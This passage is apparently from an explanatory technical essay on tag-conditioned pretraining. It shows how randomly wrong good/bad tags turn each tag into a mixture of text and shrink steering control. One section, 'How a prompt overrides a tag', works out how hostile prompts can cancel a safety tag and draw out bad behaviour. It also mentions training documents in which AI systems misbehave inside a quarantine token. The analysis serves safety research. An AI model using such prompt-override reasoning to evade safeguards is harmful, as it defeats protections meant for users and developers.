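# How random tagging errors weaken control in tag-conditioned language models

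## Training with tags, and what a wrong tag is

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, adjusting it a little at a time so that it gives the text in the collection a higher probability. In a variant called conditional training, they put a tag in front of each passage, a special token that describes the passage, for example as "good" or "bad". After training, a user who wants good text supplies the good tag, and the model continues from there.

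The method relies on correct tags. Nobody can check billions of sentences by hand, so the tagging is done by a classifier, a reward model (a network that scores text by human preference) or a fixed rule, all of which make mistakes. Each mistake puts bad text under the good tag or good text under the bad one. These mistakes weaken the user's control over the model by an amount that can be predicted with elementary probability.

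### How a tag changes what the model learns

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole passage x, with tokens x₁ to xₙ:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Training raises these factors on the text of the corpus, so a model that has learned well comes close to matching the corpus's frequencies. The training objective doesn't favour polite continuations, so if three in ten comments about a late bus go on to insult the driver, about three in ten of the model's continuations will too.

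A tag c adds one more item to the right of every bar:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, an early large model of this kind, wrote the change in just this form. The model still predicts the next token, only now with the tag in view. Take a two-sentence comment:

> The bus was late again. The driver is a moron.

With a tag before each sentence (the capitals stand in for special tokens) it becomes:

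> GOOD The bus was late again. BAD The driver is a moron.

A model trained on many comments like the untagged one learns that complaints about buses tend to become abusive, while a model trained on the tagged versions learns that the abuse follows the BAD tag.

Without a tag, the model has to infer from the context what sort of text it is continuing. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. The untagged model's prediction is a weighted average of a Wikipedia prediction and a Reddit prediction. The weights depend on the preceding text, so a few Reddit-like sentences can shift the model into a "Reddit mode". When a tag gives the source, the model no longer needs these weights.

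A tag's meaning to the model depends mostly on the text that follows it in training. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tagged documents with their web addresses, then tried scrambled (hashed) addresses, and concluded that the tag mainly serves to group documents by source. A token that is new to the vocabulary has no other source of meaning. Tagging mistakes therefore affect the model by changing the text that follows a tag, which changes what the tag means.

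### The procedure, step by step

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) described the version with good and bad tags that later work builds on. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens each. For the experiment on offensive language, they split every document into sentences and used Detoxify, a classifier for toxic comments, to estimate the probability that each sentence was toxic. A sentence's score was the negative of that probability. Sentences that scored at or above a threshold t got the good tag, and the rest got the bad tag. The models then trained as usual on the tagged text.

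To generate text, they started the model with the good tag and set the probability of both tags to zero for every token after it. Their model learns to predict tags along with words, so it could otherwise produce a bad tag partway through. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem during training by excluding the tag from the tokens the model learns to predict.

Korbak and colleagues found that tagging single sentences or lines of code worked substantially better than tagging whole documents. "Passage" below means whatever unit gets its own tag.

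### Why developers keep the bad text

Korbak and colleagues argue against deleting the sentences a developer identifies as bad. They say that removing all undesirable text severely handicaps a model, since good training text is already scarce, and that a narrower corpus can make the model less robust and amplify social biases. With tags, the model can learn from the bad text without imitating it when it writes.

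Some evidence suggests that deleting unsafe data can make a model less safe. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained one model on their full raw corpus and another on only the part their classifier rated safest. After fine-tuning on harmless arithmetic problems, attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time against the first model and 43.8% against the second. They attribute the increase to a lack of exposure to unsafe patterns. That is plausible, but the two corpora also differ in ways other than safety.

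Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, make a tighter comparison, using fine-tuning. They trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse hazardous biology questions, and trained one of them to also predict the hazardous answers after a special token. That version scored 74.2% on tests of general and biological knowledge, down from 79.7% before fine-tuning. The version trained only on refusals fell to 47.9%, because it also refused harmless questions. However, it suppressed the hazardous answers more, getting 1.9% of them correct, against 17.9% for the other version.

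Deleting documents works better than tagging them when the aim is to keep a model ignorant of a topic. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which rigorous filtering left models deeply ignorant of a targeted technical topic, though it also reports that filtering out discussion of misaligned AI helped less than adding documents about well-behaved AI.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) adds the practical reason that developers cannot always identify the bad data, or remove it without harming capabilities. The difficulty of identifying bad data is a problem for tagging too. If a sentence should be deleted but is too subtle for a filter to catch, a tagger will also miss it and give it the good tag.

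Cost is another reason to use a small tagger, which probably makes more mistakes. Castillo and colleagues, whose labels are far more detailed than good and bad, estimate that labelling a corpus large enough to train on without repetition would take around half the compute of the pretraining run. Korbak and colleagues expect a much lower relative cost for a simple score, partly because the scoring model can be small.

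### From control codes to tagged pretraining

Castillo and colleagues trace the practice of conditioning text on explicit attributes to Ficler and Goldberg in 2017. Two years later, CTRL applied it on a large scale, with 1.63 billion parameters and 140 gigabytes of text. Its tags, which Keskar and colleagues called control codes, mostly recorded where a text came from, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. Changing the code changed how the model continued the same opening words. Given "A knife", it wrote "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well" under the reviews code and a passage with a scream and a spider under the horror code.

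A code that records a fact about the file is hard to get wrong. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues used tags that could more easily be false, because they depended on a scorer's judgment of whether a sentence was offensive, leaked personal information or broke the style rules for Python code. They reported that training with these tags led to up to ten times less unwanted content than ordinary training.

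Both lines of work have continued. Gao and colleagues tagged training text with its source and found that a model with 1.6 billion parameters matched ordinary training while using 33% less data. They could also steer the model by starting its prompt with Wikipedia's web address, which made its output less toxic. In the same year, Maini and colleagues added a harmfulness tag to unsafe text only.

Most of the 2026 work uses a tag to confine behavior that developers want to keep out of ordinary use. Lee and colleagues mark hazardous sentences with a token that the public cannot supply. O'Brien and colleagues train on documents in which AI systems behave badly only in a "quarantine" context, named by a new token, and then fine-tune on bad advice inside that context. Prompts that resembled the training context still brought back some of the bad behavior without the token, and an ordinary written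 instruction worked as well as the token or better overall. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) covers a related method that adds written reflections, instead of tags, to selected documents. Castillo and colleagues replace the pair of tags with a vocabulary of 844 features, supplied through a separate channel that the text cannot overwrite.

### Counting the mistakes

A passage's *true class* is the class, good or bad, that a perfect judge would assign to it. Such a judge nearly exists for Python style, because the rules are public and a program can check them, but it is an idealization for offensiveness, since people disagree about what is offensive. The *base rate*, π, is the share of passages whose true class is bad. The *flip rate*, ε, is the probability that a passage gets the wrong tag.

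The *contamination* of the good tag, a, is the share of text under it that is truly bad. The contamination of the bad tag, b, is the share of text under it that is truly good.

It is easy to take a flip rate for a contamination, and they can be very far apart. Here is a hypothetical corpus of 1,000 passages with a base rate of 10% and a flip rate of 10%:

| True class | Under the good tag | Under the bad tag | Total |
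|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Bad | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

In each row, one passage in ten has the wrong tag, but the share of misplaced passages differs between the columns. Only 10 of the 820 passages under the good tag are bad, so a is about 1.2%. Under the bad tag, 90 of the 180 passages are good, so b is 50%. This happens because good passages are so common that a tenth of them equals all the bad passages that were tagged correctly. Contamination is therefore measured within each tag, whereas the flip rate is measured within each true class. The model learns from the mix of passages under each tag, because its training data includes the tag and the text but not the true class.

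An "error rate" is therefore incomplete without a statement of what it is a percentage of. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), which describes an experiment with deliberate filtering mistakes, is a good example to follow. It treats missed bad examples and wrongly caught clean ones as separate errors and defines the denominators of its percentages.

The last term is the *tag gap*, the difference in some measured behavior between outputs under the bad tag and outputs under the good tag. It shows how much the user can change that behavior by switching tags. Gao and colleagues give a real example in which web addresses serve as tags. The same model answered 53.6% of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of 4chan, a forum notorious for offensive posts, and 60.9% when it began with the address of a trivia site, a gap of 7.3 percentage points. If the two scores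 were equal, the tag would be useless for steering that behavior, however good the answers were.

### Four things that go by the name of noise

*Random flips* are tagging errors that don't depend on the wording of the passage. The noise is uniform when every passage, good or bad, has the same chance of being mistagged. Real taggers seldom err this way, but an experimenter can produce uniform noise exactly by swapping a chosen share of correct tags at random.

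Classifiers mostly make *errors that depend on the text*. A toxicity classifier may consistently flag friendly sentences that contain a swear word and pass polite sentences full of contempt. Lee and colleagues score a sentence's hazard by its similarity to a direction that they derive from keyword matches, in a field where harmless and dangerous texts share much of their vocabulary. A model can learn the pattern in such errors. The bad tag may come to stand for swearing, for example, and still strongly affect what the model writes, but it would then control swearing instead of toxicity.

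*A debatable threshold* can give many passages a tag that a reader would dispute, even if every score is accurate. In the toxicity experiment of Korbak and colleagues, the threshold was a probability of about 0.00056, so a sentence with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being toxic got the bad tag. Lee and colleagues chose a threshold that marked 40.5% of their biology corpus as hazardous. They note that a broad marking puts the token on harmless material, while a narrow one leaves it off hazardous material. Moving the threshold makes one tag more accurate and the other less accurate, and it affects passages with scores near the threshold.

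*Missing tags* are often deliberate. Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved general ability and reduced alignment only negligibly. They mention that Google's PaLM 2 used control tokens on only a fraction of its data. Gao and colleagues drop the tags for the last tenth of training so that the model also works without them. If each kind of text has its own tag, an untagged passage contaminates neither. But if only unsafe text gets a tag, as in the scheme of Maini and colleagues, a passage missing its tag looks exactly like one judged safe.

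The central claim is that a model trained on randomly flipped tags learns, for each tag, the mixture of good and bad text that has that tag in the training data. Its tag gap therefore shrinks to 1 − a − b times the gap it would have with perfect tags.

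## Theory: why wrong tags turn each tag into a mixture

P_good gives the probability of each possible passage among those whose true class is good, and P_bad does the same for those whose true class is bad. A model that had learned perfectly from perfect tags would sample from P_good after the good tag and from P_bad after the bad tag. When some of the tags are wrong, it instead samples from a mixture of the two distributions after each tag.

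### Two mixtures

Pick a passage at random from everything under the good tag. It is truly good with probability 1 − a and truly bad with probability a, so the probability of picking some particular passage x is

p(x | good tag) = (1 − a) × p(x | truly good, good tag) + a × p(x | truly bad, good tag)

This holds for any tagger, however odd its mistakes, because it only splits the passages under the tag into two groups. The next step needs random flips. If the mistakes don't depend on a passage's wording once its true class is fixed, then the bad passages that ended up under the good tag are a fair sample of all bad passages. Their distribution is P_bad, and the good passages under the tag likewise follow P_good:

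p(x | good tag) = (1 − a) × P_good(x) + a × P_bad(x)

The same reasoning for the bad tag gives

p(x | bad tag) = b × P_good(x) + (1 − b) × P_bad(x)

In *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models*, Na, Kim and colleagues (2024) write out this step for generative models with any number of classes. They study diffusion models, which make images by gradually removing noise, but the algebra doesn't depend on the data being images. They point out that a model trained in the ordinary way on noisy labels learns the mixture, so it produces some samples of the wrong class.

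In a mixture, each passage comes whole from one class or the other. With a at 5%, a model given the good tag writes an abusive comment about the late bus one time in twenty and an ordinary comment the other nineteen times. It doesn't write twenty comments that are all slightly rude. (How it behaves partway through a comment, token by token, is a separate matter.)

The independence assumption requires only that every bad passage has the same chance of being mistagged, and likewise every good passage. The two rates can differ, so a tagger may miss bad passages far more often than it wrongly flags good ones. The assumption fails when errors depend on the text, as when a tagger flags friendly swearing. The good text under the bad tag is then only the part of P_good that contains swearing, and the two equations no longer describe what the model learns.

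### Mutually contaminated distributions

Scott, Blanchard and Handy proposed this pair of equations in 2013 as a model of classification with wrong labels. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues developed it at greater length in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013). The model is usually called "mutually contaminated distributions" because each class's sample contains some examples from the other class.

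The motivating case came from nuclear safeguards. A detector that counts neutrons also responds to gamma rays, so physicists want a classifier that separates the two kinds of pulse. Training it requires samples of each. A strong gamma source gives an almost pure gamma sample, with a few stray neutrons from the background. But the fission that produces neutrons also produces gamma rays, so the "neutron" sample may be about half gamma rays. Both samples are impure without anyone mislabelling a pulse. Tags that record a source can be impure in the same way. A rude forum's web address is also attached to its polite posts, so a user who treats the address as a tag for "rude" gets a contaminated tag even though every address is correct.

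*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) shows that random label flips and data with labels for only one class are both special cases of this framework. The second case resembles a scheme that tags only unsafe text. If the tagger misses some unsafe passages but never flags a safe one, everything tagged unsafe is unsafe, while the untagged text is a mixture of safe and unsafe passages.

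### The gap shrinks by one factor

Let f be any measurement that gives each passage a number, such as 1 for a passage with an insult and 0 for one without, or a toxicity score, or a word count. Let G be its average over P_good and B its average over P_bad. Averages over a mixture are weighted averages, so

average under the bad tag = b × G + (1 − b) × B

average under the good tag = (1 − a) × G + a × B

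Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

tag gap = (1 − a − b) × (B − G)

Perfect tags would give a gap of B − G, so 1 − a − b is the retained share of that gap. It equals the share of bad text under the bad tag, 1 − b, minus the share of bad text under the good tag, a. For example, if 95% of the text under the bad tag is bad and 5% of the text under the good tag is bad, 90% of the gap remains.

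The factor doesn't depend on f, so if random flips shrink the gap in toxicity by a tenth, they also shrink the gap in sentence length, or in any other average over passages, by a tenth. If wrong tags shrink the gap in one behavior by a tenth and the gap in another by half, either the flips weren't random or the model hasn't learned the distributions accurately.

The closest published result concerns fairness. In *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) study how to train classifiers that treat two groups alike when some records of group membership are wrong. They measure unfairness as the difference in average loss between the groups, and show that the wrong records multiply this difference by exactly 1 − a − b. To keep the true difference below some limit, a developer must therefore keep the measured difference below a lower limit. If we replace the groups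 with tags and the loss with a behavior, the difference between groups becomes the tag gap.

The same factor appears in measures of how well a classifier separates two classes. Menon and colleagues found it in a measure of ranking and in the balanced error, which is the mean of the error rates on the two classes. Random guessing gives a balanced error of one half whether or not the labels are clean, and contamination multiplies the distance of every other score from one half by 1 − a − b. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) analyzes the substitute losses that developers minimize in training. The factor appears there too, but with extra terms that can change which classifier performs best. These terms are harmless if the loss is symmetric, meaning that its values for a right answer and an equally confident wrong one always sum to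 the same constant.

The result applies only to averages, but some evaluations draw many samples for each prompt and keep only the worst. Suppose a and b are both 5% and an evaluator draws 25 samples. Under the good tag, the chance that at least one sample is bad is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. Under the bad tag, it is practically 100%. Perfect tags would give 0% and 100%, so wrong tags shrink the gap between the two tags from 100 points to 28 on this measure, although the gap per passage is still 90.

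If a + b equals 1, the two mixtures are identical and the tags are useless, which Lamy and colleagues compare to never having recorded the attribute. If a + b is more than 1, the tags still work, but with their names swapped. Blanchard and colleagues therefore assume a sum below 1, which they describe as a majority of labels being correct on average. They add that either a or b may be very close to 1 if the other is small enough. This happens when bad text is rare.

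### From flip rates to contamination

The contaminations depend on how often the tagger errs and on how common each class is. To allow for unequal errors, let ρ_good be the probability that a truly good passage gets the bad tag (a false alarm) and ρ_bad the probability that a truly bad passage gets the good tag (a miss). With base rate π, the share of all passages under the bad tag is

q = π(1 − ρ_bad) + (1 − π)ρ_good

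The first term counts bad passages tagged correctly, and the second counts false alarms. Bayes' rule then amounts to dividing the misplaced passages under each tag by all the passages under it:

a = πρ_bad / (1 − q)

b = (1 − π)ρ_good / q

Menon and colleagues derive the same two expressions in their own notation. Putting them into 1 − a − b takes a few lines. Since 1 − b equals π(1 − ρ_bad)/q, subtracting a over a common denominator gives π(1 − ρ_bad − q) / (q(1 − q)). The bracket in the numerator equals (1 − π)(1 − ρ_good − ρ_bad), so

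retained share = π(1 − π)(1 − ρ_good − ρ_bad) / (q(1 − q))

The sign depends only on the factor 1 − ρ_good − ρ_bad, which is zero for a tagger that ignores the text. Such a tagger can still have high overall accuracy, so accuracy is a poor guide to how well the tags will steer the model. For example, if 1% of the passages in a corpus are bad and a tagger puts the bad tag on 1% of passages at random, it is right 98% of the time, because most passages are good and get the good tag. But its false-alarm rate is 1% and its miss rate is 99%, which add up to 1, so the factor is zero and the tags carry no information about which passages are bad.

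For uniform flips, both rates equal ε. If the classes are also balanced (π = 0.5), then q is also 0.5, a and b both equal ε, and the retained share is 1 − 2ε. The factor of 2 appears because each flip removes a passage from one tag and adds it to the other.

Two hypothetical corpora show how much the base rate matters. Both have a flip rate of 5%.

In the first, half the passages are bad. Each tag has 5% of the wrong text under it, and 90% of the gap survives.

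In the second, 1% of the passages are bad, so out of 100,000 passages, 1,000 are bad and 99,000 are good. The tagger puts the bad tag on 950 of the bad passages and 4,950 of the good ones. The good tag covers 94,100 passages, 50 of them bad, so a is about 0.05%. The bad tag covers 5,900 passages, 4,950 of them good, so b is about 84%, which leaves only about 16% of the gap.

The general formula gives these retained shares for other combinations:

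| Base rate of bad text | Flip rate 1% | Flip rate 5% | Flip rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 90% | 80% |
| 20% | 96% | 81% | 67% |
| 10% | 92% | 67% | 49% |
| 1% | 50% | 16% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 2% | 1% |

Balanced classes are always the best case for uniform flips, so applying 1 − 2ε to a corpus with little bad text overestimates the control that remains, possibly by a lot. Comparing the flip rate with the base rate of bad text gives a quick estimate. When they are equal, exactly half the text under the bad tag is good, and the retained share is about one half or a little less so long as bad text is uncommon. A tagger with a 1% flip rate is excellent for bad text that makes up a tenth of the corpus, but if bad text makes up only a thousandth, about ten in eleven passages under the bad tag are good.

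### Which setting suffers

The gap between the good and bad settings can shrink because the good setting gets worse or because the bad setting gets milder. When bad text is rare, nearly all of the shrinkage comes from the bad setting.

In the corpus with 1% bad text, a model trained without tags would write a bad passage one time in a hundred. With the good tag, a tagged model writes one about once in 1,900 passages, which is close to what perfect tags would achieve. With the bad tag, it writes bad text only 16% of the time, where perfect tags would give 100%. The balanced corpus keeps 90% of its tag gap, yet its good tag produces bad text 5% of the time, nearly a hundred times as often as the good tag in the 1% corpus, which keeps only 16% of its gap. The two corpora started with very different amounts of bad text, so this comparison doesn't show which tagger is better. But a small tag gap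 is no evidence that the good tag works poorly. Experimenters need to measure the good tag's output directly, preferably against a model trained without tags.

In the rare-text corpus, the bad tag still has a strong effect on bad passages when measured as a ratio rather than a difference, although it can't make them common. Any given bad passage is about 300 times as likely under the bad tag as under the good one (16% against 0.05%), while a good passage is 0.84 times as likely. In the balanced corpus, the corresponding ratios are 19 and 1/19.

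The loss matters little to a developer who only generates with the good tag, even if much of the text with the bad tag is harmless. It matters more when the developer wants to generate the marked kind of text on purpose, for instance to produce examples for testing a filter, or when a special token is supposed to keep hazardous knowledge separate from everything else.

For the developer with 1% bad text, misses make the good setting less clean, but false alarms do most to shrink the gap between the two settings. Eliminating misses while false alarms stay at 5% would make the good tag perfectly clean but raise the retained share only from 16.0% to 16.8%. Eliminating false alarms while misses stay at 5% would raise it to 99.95% and leave the good tag about as clean as before. False alarms are also easier to find, since they all sit under the bad tag. In the example, a second, more careful check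 of 5,900 passages would catch every one of them, whereas finding the 50 misses would require searching 94,100.

### Distance and information

A more general measure of the difference between two distributions is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one set of passages. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Membership in a set is itself a behavior with the values 0 and 1, so the result for the tag gap applies to every set, and the largest difference shrinks by the same factor:

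distance between the tagged mixtures = (1 − a − b) × distance between P_good and P_bad

The distance determines how well someone can guess the tag from one output. If they know that each tag was equally likely, their best guess is correct with probability (1 + distance)/2. When good and bad text never overlap, the best guess is always right with perfect tags. It is right 95% of the time with 90% of the distance left, and 58% of the time with 16% left, which is not much better than a coin toss.

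Mutual information answers a related question, namely how much knowing the tag reduces the uncertainty about the text on average. The unit here is the nat, which belongs to natural logarithms; one bit is 0.693 nats. Information shrinks faster than the gap. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, surveyed results on how much a noisy step destroys. For a step that flips a two-valued signal with probability ε, total variation falls to at most 1 − 2ε of its former value, and information falls to at most (1 − 2ε)². Independence enters here again. If flips are random within each class, the text is related to the tag only through the true class, so everything that connects text and tag has to pass through the noisy step. It follows that

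information between tag and text ≤ (1 − 2ε)² × information between true class and text

This ceiling holds at every base rate. The square appears because small shifts in probability carry very little information. Suppose the classes are balanced. A tag that moves the probability of bad text from 50% to 60% provides about 0.02 nats. A tag that moves it to 70% provides about 0.08 nats, four times as much for twice the shift.

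The actual loss can be greater than the ceiling requires. Take balanced classes that a reader can always tell apart, and a flip rate of 10%. With perfect tags, text and tag share log 2, or 0.693 nats. With the flips they share

log 2 − H(ε), where H(ε) = −ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε)

H(0.1) is 0.325 nats, which leaves 0.368 nats, or 53% of the clean value, compared with a ceiling of 64%. The tag gap in the same example is 80% of its clean value.

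Guo (2026), in *A Sharp Mutual Information Bound for Binary Pairs*, offers a proof that this is as good as it gets. The proof covers all pairs of two-valued variables with the same worst-case rate of information loss, and among these none shares more information than a balanced pair with symmetric flips. For symmetric flips the bound is older, so the figure of 0.368 doesn't depend on the new proof. Guo's paper also contains a formula for the ceiling under unequal flip rates:

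(√((1 − ρ_good)(1 − ρ_bad)) − √(ρ_good × ρ_bad))²

For equal rates it reduces to (1 − 2ε)². With 5% false alarms and 30% misses, at most 48% of the information survives.

In the corpus with 1% bad text and 5% flips, the flips reduce the tags' information less than they reduce the gap. If a reader can again always tell the classes apart, perfect tags would share only 0.056 nats with each passage, since a tag that almost always has the same value can't be very informative. The flips reduce this to 0.026 nats, or 46% of its value with perfect tags, while the gap falls to 16%. The information falls less because it depends on ratios of probabilities, and the ratio for bad passages stays large.

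### What training gains from the tag

Mutual information matters for training because it equals the most that a tag can reduce the loss, which is the average of −log p over the corpus. At best, a model that ignores the tag can reduce the loss to the entropy of the text, and one that uses the tag can reduce it to the entropy of the text given the tag. The difference is by definition the mutual information between the tag and the text.

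With balanced, separable classes, attending to the tag lowers the loss by 0.693 nats per passage if the tags are perfect and by 0.368 if a tenth of them are wrong. For a 20-token sentence, that is about 0.035 and 0.018 nats per token. In the rare-text corpus, it is about 0.003 and 0.001. These amounts are small compared with what else a model can learn about a sentence from its grammar and subject.

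A model should therefore learn the tag more slowly when the flip rate is higher, and a small or briefly trained model may never learn it fully. The measured gap would then be smaller than 1 − a − b predicts, because the formula assumes that the model has learned both mixtures accurately. This is an inference from the size of the numbers, and the amount of training data counts against it. Assuming twenty or thirty tokens per sentence, even the small models of Korbak and colleagues were each trained on over a hundred million tagged sentences. A small gain that recurs that often may be enough for a model to learn the tag fully.

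Work on classifiers supports the idea that contaminated labels make data less useful for learning. In the guarantees of Menon and colleagues, the bound on the error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − a − b), and they conclude that heavy noise requires more samples. Scott and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Label Proportions*, found that when combining datasets with different contamination, the best weights for their error bound are proportional to sample size times (1 − a − b)². By that measure, an example from a dataset with a retained share of 90% counts as 0.81 of a clean one. At a retained share of 16%, it takes about 39 examples to replace one clean example. Nobody has shown that these figures carry over to language models, which learn a lot from a passage regardless of its tag.

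### Why more data doesn't help, and what might

For a classifier, enough data can make up for random flips. Blanchard and colleagues prove that contamination preserves the ranking of examples by how strongly they point to one class over the other, and only moves the threshold at which a classifier should switch its answer. Menon and colleagues show that a classifier with the lowest balanced error on the flawed labels also has the lowest balanced error on the correct ones, so a developer can train on the flawed labels as though they were correct.

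A generative model learns to reproduce the text under each tag, including the mistagged text, and with more data it matches this mixture more exactly. A classifier has to find the boundary between two classes, and random flips leave that boundary in place. Classifiers are known to tolerate noisy labels for this reason, but that doesn't mean noisy tags will steer a generative model reliably.

The mixture equations can be solved for the clean distributions, however. For example,

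P_bad(x) = ((1 − a) × p(x | bad tag) − b × p(x | good tag)) / (1 − a − b)

This needs values for a and b. Blanchard and colleagues show that the tagged data alone do not determine them, because several combinations of contaminations and classes fit the same data. For example, zero contamination always fits, with the mixtures themselves as the true classes. They get a unique answer by assuming "mutual irreducibility", which means that neither class is itself a mixture containing the other. For text, this means roughly that some passages, such as bus timetables, appear almost only among good text and others, such as blatant insults, almost only among bad text, which seems reasonable.

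Under that condition, Menon and colleagues can estimate the noise from a second classifier that predicts the tag. If the tagger misses 5% of bad passages at random, even the most blatant insult has a 95% chance of carrying the bad tag, and an accurate classifier will never assign that tag a higher probability. The highest probability it assigns is therefore 1 − ρ_bad, and the lowest is ρ_good. Estimates of extremes tend to be unstable, though, and dividing by 1 − a − b magnifies their errors. The magnification is slight when the retained share is 90%, but about sixfold when it is 16%.

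Na and colleagues build the correction into training. Their network makes a separate prediction for each true class, and they train a weighted sum of these predictions to fit the wrongly labelled data, so that each prediction approaches the clean one. In their experiments, this improved how well the images matched the requested class. They prove that training with fixed weights, such as a and 1 − a, doesn't produce the clean distributions. The right weights depend on the partly finished image. They stay close to the overall contamination while the image is mostly noise, then move towards 0 or 1 as it takes shape, because its class becomes clear.

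## Theory: what the mixture does when a model writes token by token

The mixture equations give the probability of a complete passage. A language model writes one token at a time, and the proportions of the mixture change as the passage grows.

### The next-token prediction

Let s be the text so far and v a possible next token. P_good(s) is the probability that a truly good passage begins with s, and P_bad(s) is the same for bad passages. A passage under the good tag begins with s with probability

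(1 − a) × P_good(s) + a × P_bad(s)

The same formula holds for s followed by v. Dividing that second probability by the first gives the next-token prediction of an ideal model, meaning one that has learned the tagged data perfectly:

p(v | good tag, s) = w × P_good(v | s) + (1 − w) × P_bad(v | s)

where w = (1 − a)P_good(s) / ((1 − a)P_good(s) + aP_bad(s))

By Bayes' rule, w is the probability that the passage is truly good, given the good tag and everything written so far. It starts at 1 − a and changes with each token more common in one class than the other.

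Na and colleagues prove a theorem with the same structure for diffusion models. Such a model learns to change an unfinished image in a direction that is a weighted sum of the directions for the true classes. Each class's weight is the probability that it is the true class, given the label and the image so far. In their experiments on two standard sets of small images, one with 10 classes and one with 100, an average of only 1.3 classes had a weight above 0.01.

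### Some bad passages, not a little badness everywhere

Here is a hypothetical comment about a late bus, written under a good tag with 5% contamination. The middle column gives an invented figure for how much more likely the newest words are in bad text than in good text, given the preceding words.

| Text so far | Ratio for the newest words | Probability that the passage is truly good |
|---|---|---|
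| (tag only) | | 95% |
| The driver | 1 | 95% |
| The driver is a | 3 | 86% |
| The driver is a complete | 10 | 39% |
| The driver is a complete moron | 500 | 0.1% |

After "moron", the ideal model continues almost exactly as it would under a clean bad tag. If it had written "hero", w would have risen towards 100%. Averaged over many outputs, w stays at 95% at every position, because a few large falls balance many small rises. In any single output, w drifts towards 0% or 100% if the two classes differ enough to tell apart. The result is the same as tossing a biased coin to choose a class before the first word, then writing the whole passage from that class.

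An average toxicity score of 0.05 could come from this pattern or from mild rudeness in every output, but the spread of the scores can distinguish the two. Korbak and colleagues also report the expected highest score among 25 samples and the share of samples above a threshold. They found that the large improvements from tagging extended to the worst samples. This fits a smaller share of bad passages, although it doesn't show that wrong tags caused the ones that remained.

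### How a prompt overrides a tag

A prompt also counts as text so far, so it changes w before the model has written anything. The effect is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of good divided by the probability of bad:

log-odds of good = ln((1 − a)/a) + ln(P_good(prompt)/P_bad(prompt))

The first term comes from the tag and the second from the prompt. At a contamination of 1%, the first term is ln 99, or 4.6 nats. A prompt that is 100 times as likely in bad text as in good text contributes −4.6 nats and cancels it, so the continuation is about as likely to come from bad text as from good. Ten words that are each 1.6 times as likely in bad text as in good text, given the words before them, are enough to reach that factor of 100.

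With a clean tag, a is zero and the first term is infinite, so no prompt that occurs in good text can cancel it. After an insult, the ideal model would continue as good text does, perhaps by reporting who said it or by apologizing. Going from 1% to zero therefore matters much more for hostile prompts than for ordinary use. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that if the bad component is sufficiently distinct, some prompt can bring it out however small its share. The prompt length guaranteed to be enough grows only with the logarithm of one over that share.

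There is good evidence that real models add up evidence in roughly this way. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, whether it would say various statements. Before each question they placed up to 128 example answers that fitted a persona, such as a narcissist. They also added a vector to the model's internal activations, which in their theory shifts the log-odds by a constant whatever the prompt, much as a tag does here. A formula that adds the two effects predicted the model's answers on held-out data with an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas. The probability of a persona's answer changed slowly at first, then quickly around 50%, then slowly again.

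The model differed from the ideal in that the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples. If the same is true of tagged models, overriding a tag takes a longer prompt than the formula suggests. But Bigelow and colleagues didn't test tags, and they chose personas that the model could pick up within 128 examples. Their results support the idea that evidence adds up, but they don't measure how many nats a tag is worth in practice.

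### The base rate and the tag contribute separately

For uniform flips, the first term splits in two:

ln((1 − a)/a) = ln((1 − π)/π) + ln((1 − ε)/ε)

The log-odds that the text is good, given its tag, are the sum of a term from the base rate and a term from the tag. At a flip rate of 5%, a good tag adds 2.9 nats and a bad tag subtracts 2.9, whatever the corpus. In a balanced corpus the base rate adds nothing, so a prompt 19 times as likely in bad text as in good text cancels the good tag. In a corpus with 1% bad text, the base rate adds another 4.6 nats, so the prompt must be about 1,900 times as likely in bad text to cancel both terms.

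The tag gap therefore depends on the prompt. In the corpus with 1% bad text, the unprompted gap was only 16% of its clean value. A prompt that is 99 times as likely in bad text as in good text exactly offsets the base rate. As in the balanced corpus, 5% of continuations are then bad under the good tag and 95% under the bad tag, a gap of 90 points. Two evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same model's tags work if one used hostile prompts and the other used none.

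When the two kinds of error have different rates, the good tag contributes ln((1 − ρ_good)/ρ_bad) nats, so resistance to prompts depends mostly on the miss rate, ρ_bad. If both rates start at 5%, reducing misses to 1% adds 1.6 nats, while eliminating false alarms adds only 0.05.

### How sampling settings hide contamination

Programs that generate text often alter the model's probabilities before they choose a token. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a temperature below 1 favours tokens that were already likely. A top-p cut keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches p and discards the rest.

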